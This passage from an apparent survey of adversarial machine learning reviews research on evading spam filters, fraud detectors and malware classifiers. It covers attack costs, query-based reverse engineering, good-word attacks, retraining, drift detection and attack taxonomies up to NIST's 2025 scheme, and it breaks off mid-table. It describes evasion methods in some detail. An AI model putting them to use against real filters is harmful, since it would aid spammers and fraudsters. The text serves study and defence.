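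Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, studied how large the unavoidable loss can get by letting the attacker move first and then giving the owner the best possible rule against the attack. In one simulation, the classifier uses a single measurement, which averages 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones. The two groups hardly overlap, and before the attack the best rule misclassifies only 0.22% of items. The attacker can then multiply the measurement for every bad item by a constant. By calculation from their settings, multiplying by 4 spreads the bad items so widely across the range of the good ones that even the best rule misses about 45% of the bad items and blocks nearly 5% of the good ones.

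In another of their examples, 80% of items are bad, and the classifier looks for one warning sign, such as a blacklisted address, which appears in 80% of bad items and 10% of good ones. If blocking a good item does six times as much harm as missing a bad one, the owner's best option is to accept everything once an attacker removes the sign from at least 81% of the bad items that carry it. If it does only three times as much harm, and the attacker removes the sign from between 59% and 91% of them, the owner's best option is to block everything, including the good items. So although an attack cannot raise the false positive rate of a fixed classifier, the owner's best response may raise it a great deal.

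These calculations hold the attack fixed while the owner chooses a rule. If the filter began blocking x′, spammers would presumably start imitating something else. The owner could also reduce the "unavoidable" loss by measuring new features that separate the disguised spam from innocent mail.

### Why test accuracy gives no warning

The usual test of a classifier measures its accuracy on labelled data held out from training. It detects a model that has merely memorised its training data. It can't reveal weakness to evasion, because the malicious items in both the training and held-out data date from before the attack. In the formula, the test measures d but not s, and the damage depends on both.

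A classifier that does better in testing can lose more under attack. The Ling-Spam filter with a threshold of 5.5 caught 387 spam messages and lost 0.27 per message under attack. With the highest threshold, it caught 316 and lost only 0.22, because it had fewer catches to lose. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues warn that a set of features may work very well at first and fail once attackers respond. They therefore suggest choosing features by how well the classifier performs after both sides have adapted.

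An owner can estimate s by altering the test items. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes such a test for spam filters. The test keeps the proportion of spam the same but changes up to a fixed number of words in every spam message to make it look as innocent as possible to the filter. This is harsher than minimum-cost camouflage, where the spammer stops altering a message as soon as its score falls below the threshold. The result still depends on whether the tester has thought of the changes that real spammers will make.

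The warning signs may be just as weak after deployment. The filter loses the same number of legitimate messages as before, so recipients have no new reason to complain about missing mail. It blocks far fewer messages, 2 instead of 389 in the Ling-Spam example, but an owner without fresh labels could easily mistake that drop for a fall in spam.

Low base rates make evasion harder to notice from a classifier's accuracy. The earlier fraud detector caught 80 of the 100 frauds in a million payments and blocked 9,999 legitimate payments. If fraudsters learn to get half of the 80 detected frauds through, errors rise from 10,019 to 10,059 and accuracy falls only from 98.998% to 98.994%. But with Elkan's payoffs for a $1,000 payment, where refusing a fraud is worth $20 and approving it costs $1,000, each of the 40 newly missed frauds costs the bank $1,020, or $40,800 altogether.

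When malicious items are common, even a modest loss on each missed one adds up to a large total. Dalvi and colleagues also used a collection in which 789 of 1,431 emails were spam. Under attack, the filter's mean utility on this collection was negative because the losses from missed spam exceeded the gains from all its correct decisions. If every spam message gets through and the filter makes no other mistakes, the mean is (642 − 789)/1,431 = −0.10.

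### How attackers' behaviour changes the loss

The formula keeps the proportion of malicious items and the harm each one does fixed. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues make the first assumption explicitly, because they expect attackers not to change their numbers much in a short period. This seems doubtful over a longer period, since if evasion works, attackers have a reason to send more and newcomers to join them.

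The payoffs in the spam experiments are badly suited to comparing total utility when the volume of spam changes. Each blocked spam message is worth +1, so a perfect filter's total utility rises when more spam arrives, although no owner would want more spam. Setting the payoff to 0 for blocking spam and −2 for missing it fixes this without changing any decision or the loss formula. Each extra spam message then leaves the total unchanged if the filter blocks it and lowers the total by 2 if it doesn't.

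Attackers may also give up. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer who decides a disguise is not worth making sends the message anyway, and the filter blocks it. A real spammer might spend his time on something else. Gallego Alcalá assumes that the attacker will at least try to modify every malicious item, which is sensible for a stress test but probably too pessimistic as a forecast. In Graham-Cumming's sample from 2003–04, for instance, a fifth of the spam messages used no tricks.

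Disguising a malicious item may also make it less harmful. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers. If a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails, the attacker can send fewer from each one. The detector then misses more infected computers, but each of them sends less spam. The payoff for a missed item should therefore reflect the harm done by the altered version. If a fraudster evades detection by reducing a $1,000 transfer to $100, the bank loses $900 less, unless he sends nine more transfers of $100.

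### Is this just concept drift?

Even if evasion differs from ordinary concept drift in depending on the classifier, one could reply that regular retraining will take care of both.

There is good evidence that retraining helps. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies over 400 experiments: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test detects a change in the data. Retraining after a detected change gave much higher accuracy than never retraining and only slightly lower accuracy than retraining at regular intervals. Some changes in real malware are deliberate evasion. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify them until no scanner flags them. Retraining on real malware therefore probably counters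 some deliberate evasion as well as ordinary change.

But evasion does far more damage than an ordinary change of similar size. A couple of dozen words chosen to suit the filter were enough to defeat it. Yet when Dalvi and colleagues trained their filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on the other email collection, leaving out the base rates because these differed, the results were only marginally worse than when they trained on that other collection.

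Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, attribute the difference to attackers changing their items in whatever way defeats the current classifier. Retraining therefore gives them a new classifier to evade. Dalvi and colleagues saw this when they simulated many rounds of evasion, training a new naive Bayes model on the altered mail after each one. The innocent words that spammers had added were now common in spam, so they no longer lowered the spam score. Spammers switched to other words, and a round later the abandoned ones looked innocent again. The filter's utility kept alternating between two values.

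How much retraining helps depends on how fast the owner retrains compared with how fast attackers adapt. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a disguise that works against a new model, and the owner needs *r* days after that to collect labels and retrain. If the new model stops the old disguise completely, attackers get through for a fraction *r*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. If attackers take 7 days and the owner takes 30, that fraction is 30/37, or 81%. Halving the owner's delay to 15 days only reduces it to 68%.

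Most of the owner's delay comes from waiting for labels. The items that matter most for retraining are the ones the classifier accepted by mistake, and somebody has to discover that they were malicious, which can take a long time in fraud detection. If the owner saves effort by using the classifier's own decisions as labels, retraining makes the problem worse, because the new model learns to treat the disguised items as innocent.

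Some drift detectors try to avoid the wait by watching for changes in unlabelled data. Sethi and Kantardzic note that these detectors raise many false alarms, since most changes do no harm, and that attackers can try to avoid setting them off. The two researchers simulated such an attack on a collection of phishing websites. Between the 10,000th and 30,000th items, the attacker hid probes of the classifier among ordinary items, at a rate of 5%. Accuracy barely changed during the probing, then fell rapidly when the real attack began. Their own detector uses a second model, trained on features that the main classifier does not use. Attackers who have learned to fool one model are likely to make the two disagree, and the owner pays for labels only when disagreement rises.

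Retraining can also fail altogether if attackers imitate innocent items so well that the two classes overlap completely. Sethi and Kantardzic call this "data nullification", an idea they take from earlier work. Retraining on the same features cannot then separate the classes, so the loss is unavoidable until the owner finds new features. They conclude that it may be worth making evasion slightly easier if this keeps attacks detectable and recovery possible.

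*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested whether frequent updating protects a model. The detector, AdvDA, converts Windows programs into images and classifies them. It was updated every month with 500 recent labelled programs and tested on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. The attack's success rate, s in the loss formula, was the share of detected malware that got through after alteration. An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and made tiny changes to every pixel succeeded 100% of the time in every month, because he could recalculate the attack after each update. However, this attack altered the image directly, and there may be no working program that matches the altered image.

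Li and colleagues also tested MalGuise, an attack that alters the program itself while keeping it working and uses only the detector's score. It succeeded 13% of the time on average, compared with over 90% against an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think the main reason for the low rate is that the image model smooths out small local changes, so the monthly updates may not explain it. They counted only malware that all nine versions of the detector in their study had caught. These were the most obvious cases, so the success rate for all detected malware may be higher.

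### Evading the drift detector as well

If a drift detector is used with the classifier, an attacker has to evade both. Changes that make malware look harmless to the classifier may also make it look unusual to the detector, and two studies from 2026 measured this trade-off.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network with full knowledge of its workings, and limited how far they could move each of 2,381 features. They measured drift by comparing the network's scores for the malware before and after alteration. With a limit of 0.005 standard deviations per feature, 3.1% of the altered malware passed as harmless and the drift score was 0.10. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, 72% passed, but the drift score rose to 0.51. Adding a penalty for straying from the original features reduced both drift and the attack's success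 rate. In one version, the drift score at the higher limit fell to 0.38 and the success rate to 53%.

The attacks with little drift may have achieved almost nothing. Acharya and Zhang counted all altered malware that the network accepted, including any it would have accepted anyway, and a network with accuracy just above 95% could easily miss 3% of malware without an attack. But they also compared altered malware only with unaltered malware. A real monitor can't separate malware from harmless software, so it would measure both together, and the same attack would produce a weaker signal.

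Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, gave the attacker less knowledge and the defender a human analyst. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built substitute models from it, and looked for one set of changes to apply to all his malware. The analyst inspected the 500 programs from a month's intake that the drift detector ranked as most unusual, about 8% of the Windows programs and 12% of the Android ones. To succeed, a piece of malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

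The attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time against the classifier alone, and larger changes generally worked better. When a drift detector called CADE was added, changes beyond a certain size could lower the attacker's overall success. CADE measures how far a program is from the typical members of each class, and large changes gave the malware combinations of features unlike anything in the training data. Another detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious programs. Malware far on the harmless side of that boundary looks normal by this measure, even if no real harmless program resembles it, so some of the large changes that CADE caught worked better against Transcendent.

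## From 2005: finding a filter's weak points by querying it

A spammer who has no copy of a filter can still send it messages and see which get through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called Dalvi and colleagues' assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by testing. They named this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

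In their framework, the attacker can choose any item and learn whether the classifier accepts or rejects it. Each such test is a membership query. He starts with one accepted item and one rejected item, and he knows which features the classifier uses but not how much weight it gives them. He also has an ideal item, xᵃ, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it costs him something:

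a(x) = Σ aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The lowest cost among all accepted items is the "minimal adversarial cost", which is what Dalvi and colleagues' attacker pays for his minimum-cost camouflage.

The attacker succeeds if he finds an accepted item whose cost is at most k times this minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features, for example, doubling the features quadruples the queries. With exponential growth, a single extra feature could double the queries. The attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the classifier, since he can ignore any part of it that he would never use.

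This isn't possible against every classifier. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and rejects everything else, a spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. No usable mail filter could be that strict. Lowd and Meek concentrated on linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. These include naive Bayes and the maximum entropy or "maxent" model, whose weights are fitted directly to predict the label.

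### From two messages to a cheap disguise

Suppose first that every feature can take any numerical value. The attacker takes the rejected item and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted item. At some point the classifier's answer must change, which gives him two items that differ in only one feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. He then tests the value halfway between the two items' values for that feature and keeps halving the range until he has an item almost exactly on the boundary. Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

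Next the attacker steps back from the boundary by a known amount and moves each of the other features until the filter's answer changes. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.

Once the attacker knows the weights, he needs to change only one feature. Suppose he has to lower the score by 2. Feature A lowers it by 0.5 per unit at a cost of 1 per unit, so using A alone costs 4. Feature B lowers it by only 0.2 per unit, but each unit costs 0.2, so using B alone costs 2. A mixture would cost more than B alone. Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get as close as he likes to the minimum cost in this way with polynomially many queries. The proof assumes that the chosen feature can change as far as he needs, but many real features can't. A payment amount, for instance, can't fall below zero.

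Words are harder to probe because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the score moves in jumps. The spammer may never get a message close enough to the boundary to detect the effect of a word with a small weight. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem.

The spammer doesn't need this knowledge if every change is equally undesirable to him. He starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from his ideal message. He reverses each difference in turn and keeps the reversal if the filter still accepts the message. He then tries to replace each pair of remaining differences with a single new one, and stops when neither step shortens the list. Lowd and Meek prove that the final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

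For example, suppose the spammer is working on the earlier message, whose score had to fall by 2.295, and is down to three added words that lower it by 0.8 each. Two other words that lower it by 1.2 each would be enough on their own. But if he swaps two of his words for one of these, the total drop is only 2.0 and the filter rejects the message, so he stops at three words when two would have done. He could not get stuck at five, because if two words were enough, the stronger of them would lower the score by more than his two weakest words together, and the swap would work.

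### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested this method on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though the true error rate was probably lower because the volunteers labelled messages inconsistently. The simulated spammer could change only words from a list he might plausibly guess. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

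| Filter | Words the spammer could try | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maxent | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maxent | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The typical disguise was 10% to 17% longer than the shortest possible one, and the worst was 50% longer, well within the guarantee. The shorter list needed about a tenth of the queries and made the disguise only slightly longer, so a spammer can save many queries by guessing sensibly which words to try. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the first step, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maxent, because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's classification. A real spammer could start again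 with a different pair of messages.

Even 10,000 queries is a lot of work for one message. A list of good words is more useful because a spammer can add the words to any message.

### Good words with and without feedback

Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data in a separate study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, to measure how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. They compared spammers who could query the filter with spammers who had to guess.

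Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Adding common English words could get spam past the filter, but the spammer needed more than 800 of them. He did much better with words common in English but rare in spam, which he could find by comparing public collections of text.

A spammer who can see whether the filter accepts his messages first finds one that it only just rejects, by moving step by step between a legitimate message and a spam. He then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time and records any word that gets it accepted. To find the strongest of these words, he adds a spam-like word to the message and checks which of them still get it accepted.

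| How the spammer chose his words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maxent: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Common in English but rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures for attacks without feedback slightly overstate what a spammer could achieve, because he wouldn't know which source of words was best. News articles gave the 112-word list for naive Bayes, but a list from the same articles needed 735 words against maxent.

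Which filter was safer also depended on whether the attacker could query it. The maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail and was slightly harder to beat by guessing, but it was much easier to beat by querying because it gave a few words very large weights.

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found that worked. When spammers could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maxent filter blocked almost none. After retraining on mail that included the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. However, the spammers in this test seem to have kept using their old word lists. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

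### Evading a classifier without copying it

The method for continuous features recovers every weight in a linear classifier. For more complicated classifiers, reconstructing the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) proved that an attacker can often evade a classifier without reconstructing its boundary. Their result covers classifiers whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

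Suppose the rejected region is convex and costs add up across features, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The attacker picks a budget and, for each feature, submits one item that spends the whole budget raising that feature and another that spends it all lowering that feature. With 20 features, this takes 40 queries. If the classifier rejects all 40 items, it must also reject everything between them, so no disguise within that budget will work and he needs a larger one. If it accepts any of them, he has a disguise and can try a smaller budget. If he knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000 at the start, seven rounds, or at most 280 queries, will bring him within 10% of it.

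When the accepted region is convex, Nelson and colleagues use random walks inside it. The number of queries is still polynomial but grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of features.

Evasion can be much harder if the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal item, because a convex rejected region can then defeat every efficient method. The items at a given distance form a sphere, which has no corners to test, and an accepted item could be almost anywhere on it. By Nelson and colleagues' formula, getting within 10% of the minimum cost with 20 features takes at least 7 million queries in the worst case. For an attacker who would settle for twice the minimum, the same formula gives a lower limit of only 14. He may need many more, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from trying to get very close to the minimum.

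### When any accepted item will do

In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) dropped the penalty for moving away from an ideal item. Their attacker wants a large and varied set of items that the classifier accepts. He knows the features and their ranges but not the type of classifier, and he has 1,000 queries.

They tried two methods. In the "anchor points" attack, the attacker makes random variations of an accepted item, keeps the ones the classifier accepts, and generates new items near and between them. In the "reverse engineering" attack, he queries items close to the classifier's boundary and uses the answers to train his own linear classifier. He can then test any number of new items on this substitute model without querying the real one again.

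On average across ten datasets, 97.7% of the anchor-point items and 91.2% of the items made with the substitute model evaded linear classifiers. Only three of the datasets concern security. The table shows their evasion rates, with the anchor-point rate first and the substitute-model rate second.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93% / 71% | 8% / 11% | 99% / 98% |
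| Network intrusion | 99% / 93% | 89% / 54% | 92% / 27% |
| Telling bots from people by mouse movements | 99% / 97% | 97% / 83% | 93% / 89% |

Sethi and Kantardzic also trained classifiers on these three datasets through Google's cloud prediction service. Google didn't disclose what type of model the service used. Between 97% and 100% of the items got through. The substitute for the spam classifier labelled only 48% of the original emails correctly, yet every item made with it got through.

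These rates are weak evidence of how well a spammer could disguise a real advertisement. The linear spam classifier accepted half of the attacker's exploratory items, so finding more accepted items was easy. An accepted item might also be as useless to a spammer as the earlier holiday greeting, and some combinations of feature values may not match any email a person could write.

The very low rates for the decision tree on spam need similar caution. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) suggests that decision trees may be more resistant to attack, but the longer paper explains that this tree relied on a few features, which the random variations tended to miss. An attacker who tested features one at a time, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does, would probably find them.

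The substitute model's one clear advantage was that it produced more varied attack items. Blocking everything close to an item from an earlier attack stopped 45% of new anchor-point items on average, but on eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the items made with the substitute.

### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes query attacks by what the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, he sees the model's confidence and can estimate which small changes would lower it, while in a decision-based attack he sees only the final label. NIST describes the number of queries as the main difficulty and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. That is far fewer than in the Hotmail experiment, but researchers developed many of these methods on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, which he can't do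 with the words in an email.

An attacker can make fewer queries to the real classifier by finding a disguise that fools a substitute model and then sending it to the real one. According to NIST, disguises can transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's outputs, and others never query the target. Yang and colleagues' malware attacks relied on such transfer. NIST also mentions researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a "shadow" model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. They did this as a demonstration, and there is no known criminal use of the attack.

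### What limits querying in practice

A spammer can easily query a public mail service's filter by opening an account there and sending himself messages. Lowd and Meek weigh the number of queries against the size of the spam campaign. Sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million spam messages through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test emails may be too many.

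A rate limit helps only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose a mail service allows each account 100 test messages a day. The 3,083 queries for a basic word list against naive Bayes would then take 31 days with one account but less than 8 hours with 100. The delay gives the owner time to retrain. With the earlier formula, if the owner takes 30 days to respond to a new disguise, slowing the attacker from 7 days to 31 cuts the share of time his messages get through from 81% to 49%. If the owner retrains while the attacker is still querying, the attacker also gets answers from two different models.

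Testing a fraud detector is usually harder. If a bank freezes an account after three rejected payments, 3,000 rejected queries would use up 1,000 accounts. The feedback may also be late or misleading, since a bank can let a payment through and reverse it after a review.

Nelson and colleagues list other obstacles. The attacker may know only some of the features, and for each query he must construct a real email or program with the feature values he wants to test. Their method also requires him to send many queries close to the ideal item, which helps the owner guess what he is after. He could hide his queries among ordinary traffic, as the simulated phishing attacker did, but this would take longer. None of these obstacles affects an attacker who builds his substitute from public data, though he can't be sure that a disguise works until he uses it.

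### Do random answers help?

An owner could also make the answers unreliable. All the searches above depend on consistent answers, and one wrong answer can send a halving search to the wrong side of the boundary.

The simplest version, which gives wrong answers at random, is a poor defence because, as Lowd and Meek point out, the attacker can repeat each query and average the results. If the filter is wrong one time in ten, independently each time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker then needs five times as many queries, but the errors affect all of the owner's mail. At that error rate, the Ling-Spam filter with a penalty of 10 would block about 241 more legitimate messages and lose roughly 0.92 per message, compared with 0.27 from the word-adding attack itself.

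Randomising only the answers for items near the boundary would do less damage to ordinary mail, but the attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that he is close to the boundary he is looking for. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports theoretical work in which the defender's best policy tends to be either to randomise uniformly or not to randomise at all.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, tested a milder kind of randomness. They trained ten models on different sets of features, with some noise added to the training data, and combined about three of them, chosen at random, for each answer. In their tests, Nelson and colleagues' search method succeeded 100% of the time against a single ordinary model and 32.5% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate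 than the single model on unaltered data, at 96.5% compared with 94.2%.

Very little of this improvement came from the randomness. Without the random choice of models, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time, only about 3 percentage points more than with it. Choosing the features carefully mattered much more. Without that step, the success rate rose to 51.5%. Randomness had more effect on the number of queries the attacker needed. Attacking the full ensemble took more queries than attacking the single model in 78% of cases, compared with 66% when the choice of models wasn't random.

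The test used 600 artificial data points with ten features, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture the complexity of real applications. They don't report a test against an attacker who repeats queries. Such an attacker could average out the random choice of models, or just resend a disguised item until the classifier accepts it. If a randomised classifier accepts the item 30% of the time, ten attempts give a 97% chance that it gets through at least once, unless the system recognises the repeats.

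## 2006 to 2025: how such attacks are classified

By 2006, researchers had described several attacks on spam filters and network monitors but had no common terms for them. Graham-Cumming, for example, had called evasion "poisoning". *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a way to classify attacks. Many later researchers adopted its terms, but some changed their meanings, so two papers on "exploratory integrity attacks" may be about different things.

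### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by their influence, the security violation they cause and their specificity. An attack's influence is causative if the attacker affects the training data and exploratory otherwise. The attack violates integrity if malicious items get through, and availability if the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one or a few items, to indiscriminate, where any item of a broad kind will do.

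With two options for each, there are eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated them with attacks on a spam filter.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to miss one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to miss any one of several spams | Train the filter to block normal mail in general |
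| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one particular spam | Flood one person's inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood many people's inboxes |

In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer wants to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless messages with the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter ignores word order and trains on these as legitimate mail, it may later accept the advertisement.

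Most evasion is classified as an exploratory integrity attack. A spammer with one advertisement to send makes a targeted attack, and so does a fraudster who has got into one bank account and wants to empty it. A spammer who tries several campaigns and sends whichever gets through makes an indiscriminate attack, as does a fraudster with 1,000 stolen card numbers who doesn't care which work. The indiscriminate attacker has more chances to succeed, but Barreno and colleagues warn that the many attempts may themselves look abnormal. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, most research has concentrated on targeted attacks.

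Barreno and colleagues' example of an exploratory availability attack is sending spam with the victim's address in the "From" line. The victim then receives bounce messages, automatic replies and complaints, perhaps so many that he can't find his real mail. The attack is targeted if the spammer floods one inbox, and indiscriminate if he floods a whole organisation's. The filter may make no mistakes, because the replies aren't spam.

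They found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that someone who wants to cause disruption, but can't influence the training, has easier ways to do it. They mentioned the possibility of sending many emails with pictures, which some filters take much longer to analyse than text. NIST now classifies attacks that slow a model down or make it use more energy as "energy-latency attacks".

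### What the attacker may change

Huang and colleagues extended the scheme in 2011 by adding a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses a classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as details of its training data. This brings the number of classes to 12.

They also modeled the contest between attacker and defender as a single game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for altering the training data and a procedure A(eval) for altering the data the classifier will receive later. H then learns a classifier from the altered training data, and the defender compares the classifier's decisions on the altered later data with the true labels. In an exploratory attack, A(train) leaves the training data unchanged. The spammer's strategy in Dalvi and colleagues' model is an A(eval) that leaves innocent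 items unchanged. Barreno and colleagues had already used two such procedures, but in separate games for exploratory and causative attacks.

Attacks that need both procedures are easier to describe with a single game. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to a malicious item so that the classifier accepts it. A single game also covers a filter that retrains on recent mail, because A(eval) then affects later training data.

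Huang and colleagues also describe limits on what an attacker can change:

- **Features.** A spammer controls the text of his message but not its exact route or arrival time.
- **Amount.** Some attackers can insert a few items of their own and give them any content. Others can alter many existing items, but only slightly.
- **Class.** Outsiders can usually create or alter only malicious items, while an insider might be able to alter innocent ones.

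The type of violation depends on the attack's effect on the classifier, which may differ from the attacker's final aim. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, the attacker wanted to flood a network without setting off a detector that looked for unusual traffic volumes. He first added traffic while the detector was training, so that it would treat large swings as normal. An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link raised the detector's miss rate from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%. The later flood would make the network unavailable, but Huang and colleagues class the attack on the detector as an integrity violation because it causes false negatives.

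A spammer might train a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off, which lets all the spammer's advertisements through. This is an availability attack on the filter, even though the spammer has the same aim as one who adds good words to his messages.

### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features and of the data. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, as designers of encryption do. Features are sometimes secret, but many are standard, such as the words in an email. Huang and colleagues think designers can more reasonably assume that the data are secret, because organisations often protect user data anyway, though a spammer still knows roughly which words are common in email. An attacker who knows all three can rebuild the classifier and plan the best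 possible attack, but assuming this much knowledge may be too pessimistic.

NIST uses three labels for how much an attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack he has full knowledge, in a grey-box attack he has partial knowledge, and in a black-box attack he has little or none, though he may be able to submit queries. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who knows every probability in the filter, makes a white-box attack. Yang and colleagues' malware author, who had 10% of the training data, made a grey-box attack. Graham-Cumming's experiment with random words was a black-box attack.

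Researchers don't always use these labels the same way. Sethi and colleagues call the classifier in their attack a black box, although their attacker knows the number, range and type of its features. By NIST's definitions this is probably a grey-box attack, since NIST lists knowledge of how a system represents its data as an example of partial knowledge. Knowing the features is a large advantage because the attacker can search through their possible values. Without that knowledge, an attacker may not even know whether a change to an email affects what the filter measures.

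The labels also leave out how much feedback the attacker gets. An attacker who knows the features but can't test altered inputs may do worse than one who knows nothing but can make 100,000 queries. In Lowd and Meek's tests of good word attacks, feedback reduced the number of words needed against naive Bayes from 112 to 29.

### From a class to a test

An owner who knows the class of an attack still doesn't know how well a classifier will resist it. Before about 2010, researchers usually designed each test for one classifier and one attack. Battista Biggio and colleagues pointed out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that a designer with a different system couldn't easily reuse such tests. They proposed a general description of the attacker that covers his goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

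The attacker's goal combines the violation he wants with how targeted the attack is. His knowledge covers the same kinds of information as in Huang and colleagues' account, plus any feedback he receives. His capability is which items and features he can change, and by how much. His strategy is the best attack given his goal, knowledge and capability.

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' example wants to get a particular message accepted for less than his gain of 20. He knows the filter completely and can add words at a cost of 1 each, so his best strategy is minimum-cost camouflage. If he didn't know the filter's probabilities, he would need a different strategy, such as querying the filter or guessing which words look innocent.

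The tester then simulates the attack at increasing strengths and plots the classifier's performance at each one as a security evaluation curve. An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first point on this curve, where there is no attack. The malware results from Gallego and colleagues give five points, from an accuracy of 69% with no attack to 42% when the attacker could change four features.

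A classifier that catches more unaltered malicious inputs than another can catch fewer once attackers alter them. Lowd and Meek's maxent filter missed less unaltered spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could query it needed to add far fewer words to beat it. Which filter is better therefore probably depends on how many words spammers will add.

A security evaluation curve can't settle that, because it doesn't give the probability of each attack strength. Suppose the owner of the malware classifier expected no attack with a probability of 50%, an attacker who changes one feature with a probability of 30%, and one who changes four with a probability of 20%. The expected accuracy would be

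0.5 × 69% + 0.3 × 53% + 0.2 × 42% = 58.8%.

The curve provides the accuracies, but the owner has to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

By 2017, many researchers were using the simpler names "evasion" and "poisoning" for the two main kinds of attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) used these terms to connect older research on spam and malware with newer work on image recognition.

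### NIST's 2025 taxonomy

NIST published its current taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025, partly to create standard terms. It treats predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI. For predictive AI, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST's stages are training and deployment, which roughly correspond to Barreno and colleagues' causative and exploratory classes. The training stage is broader than the causative class because it includes attackers who change the model's parameters or code directly, without touching the training data. NIST classifies the attacker's objective as an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise.

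NIST lists six capabilities. The examples in the table apply them to spam and fraud.

| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data control | A spammer sends messages that the filter will later train on |
| Label limit | He can send these messages but can't choose their labels |
| Model control | An insider changes the weights in a bank's fraud detector |
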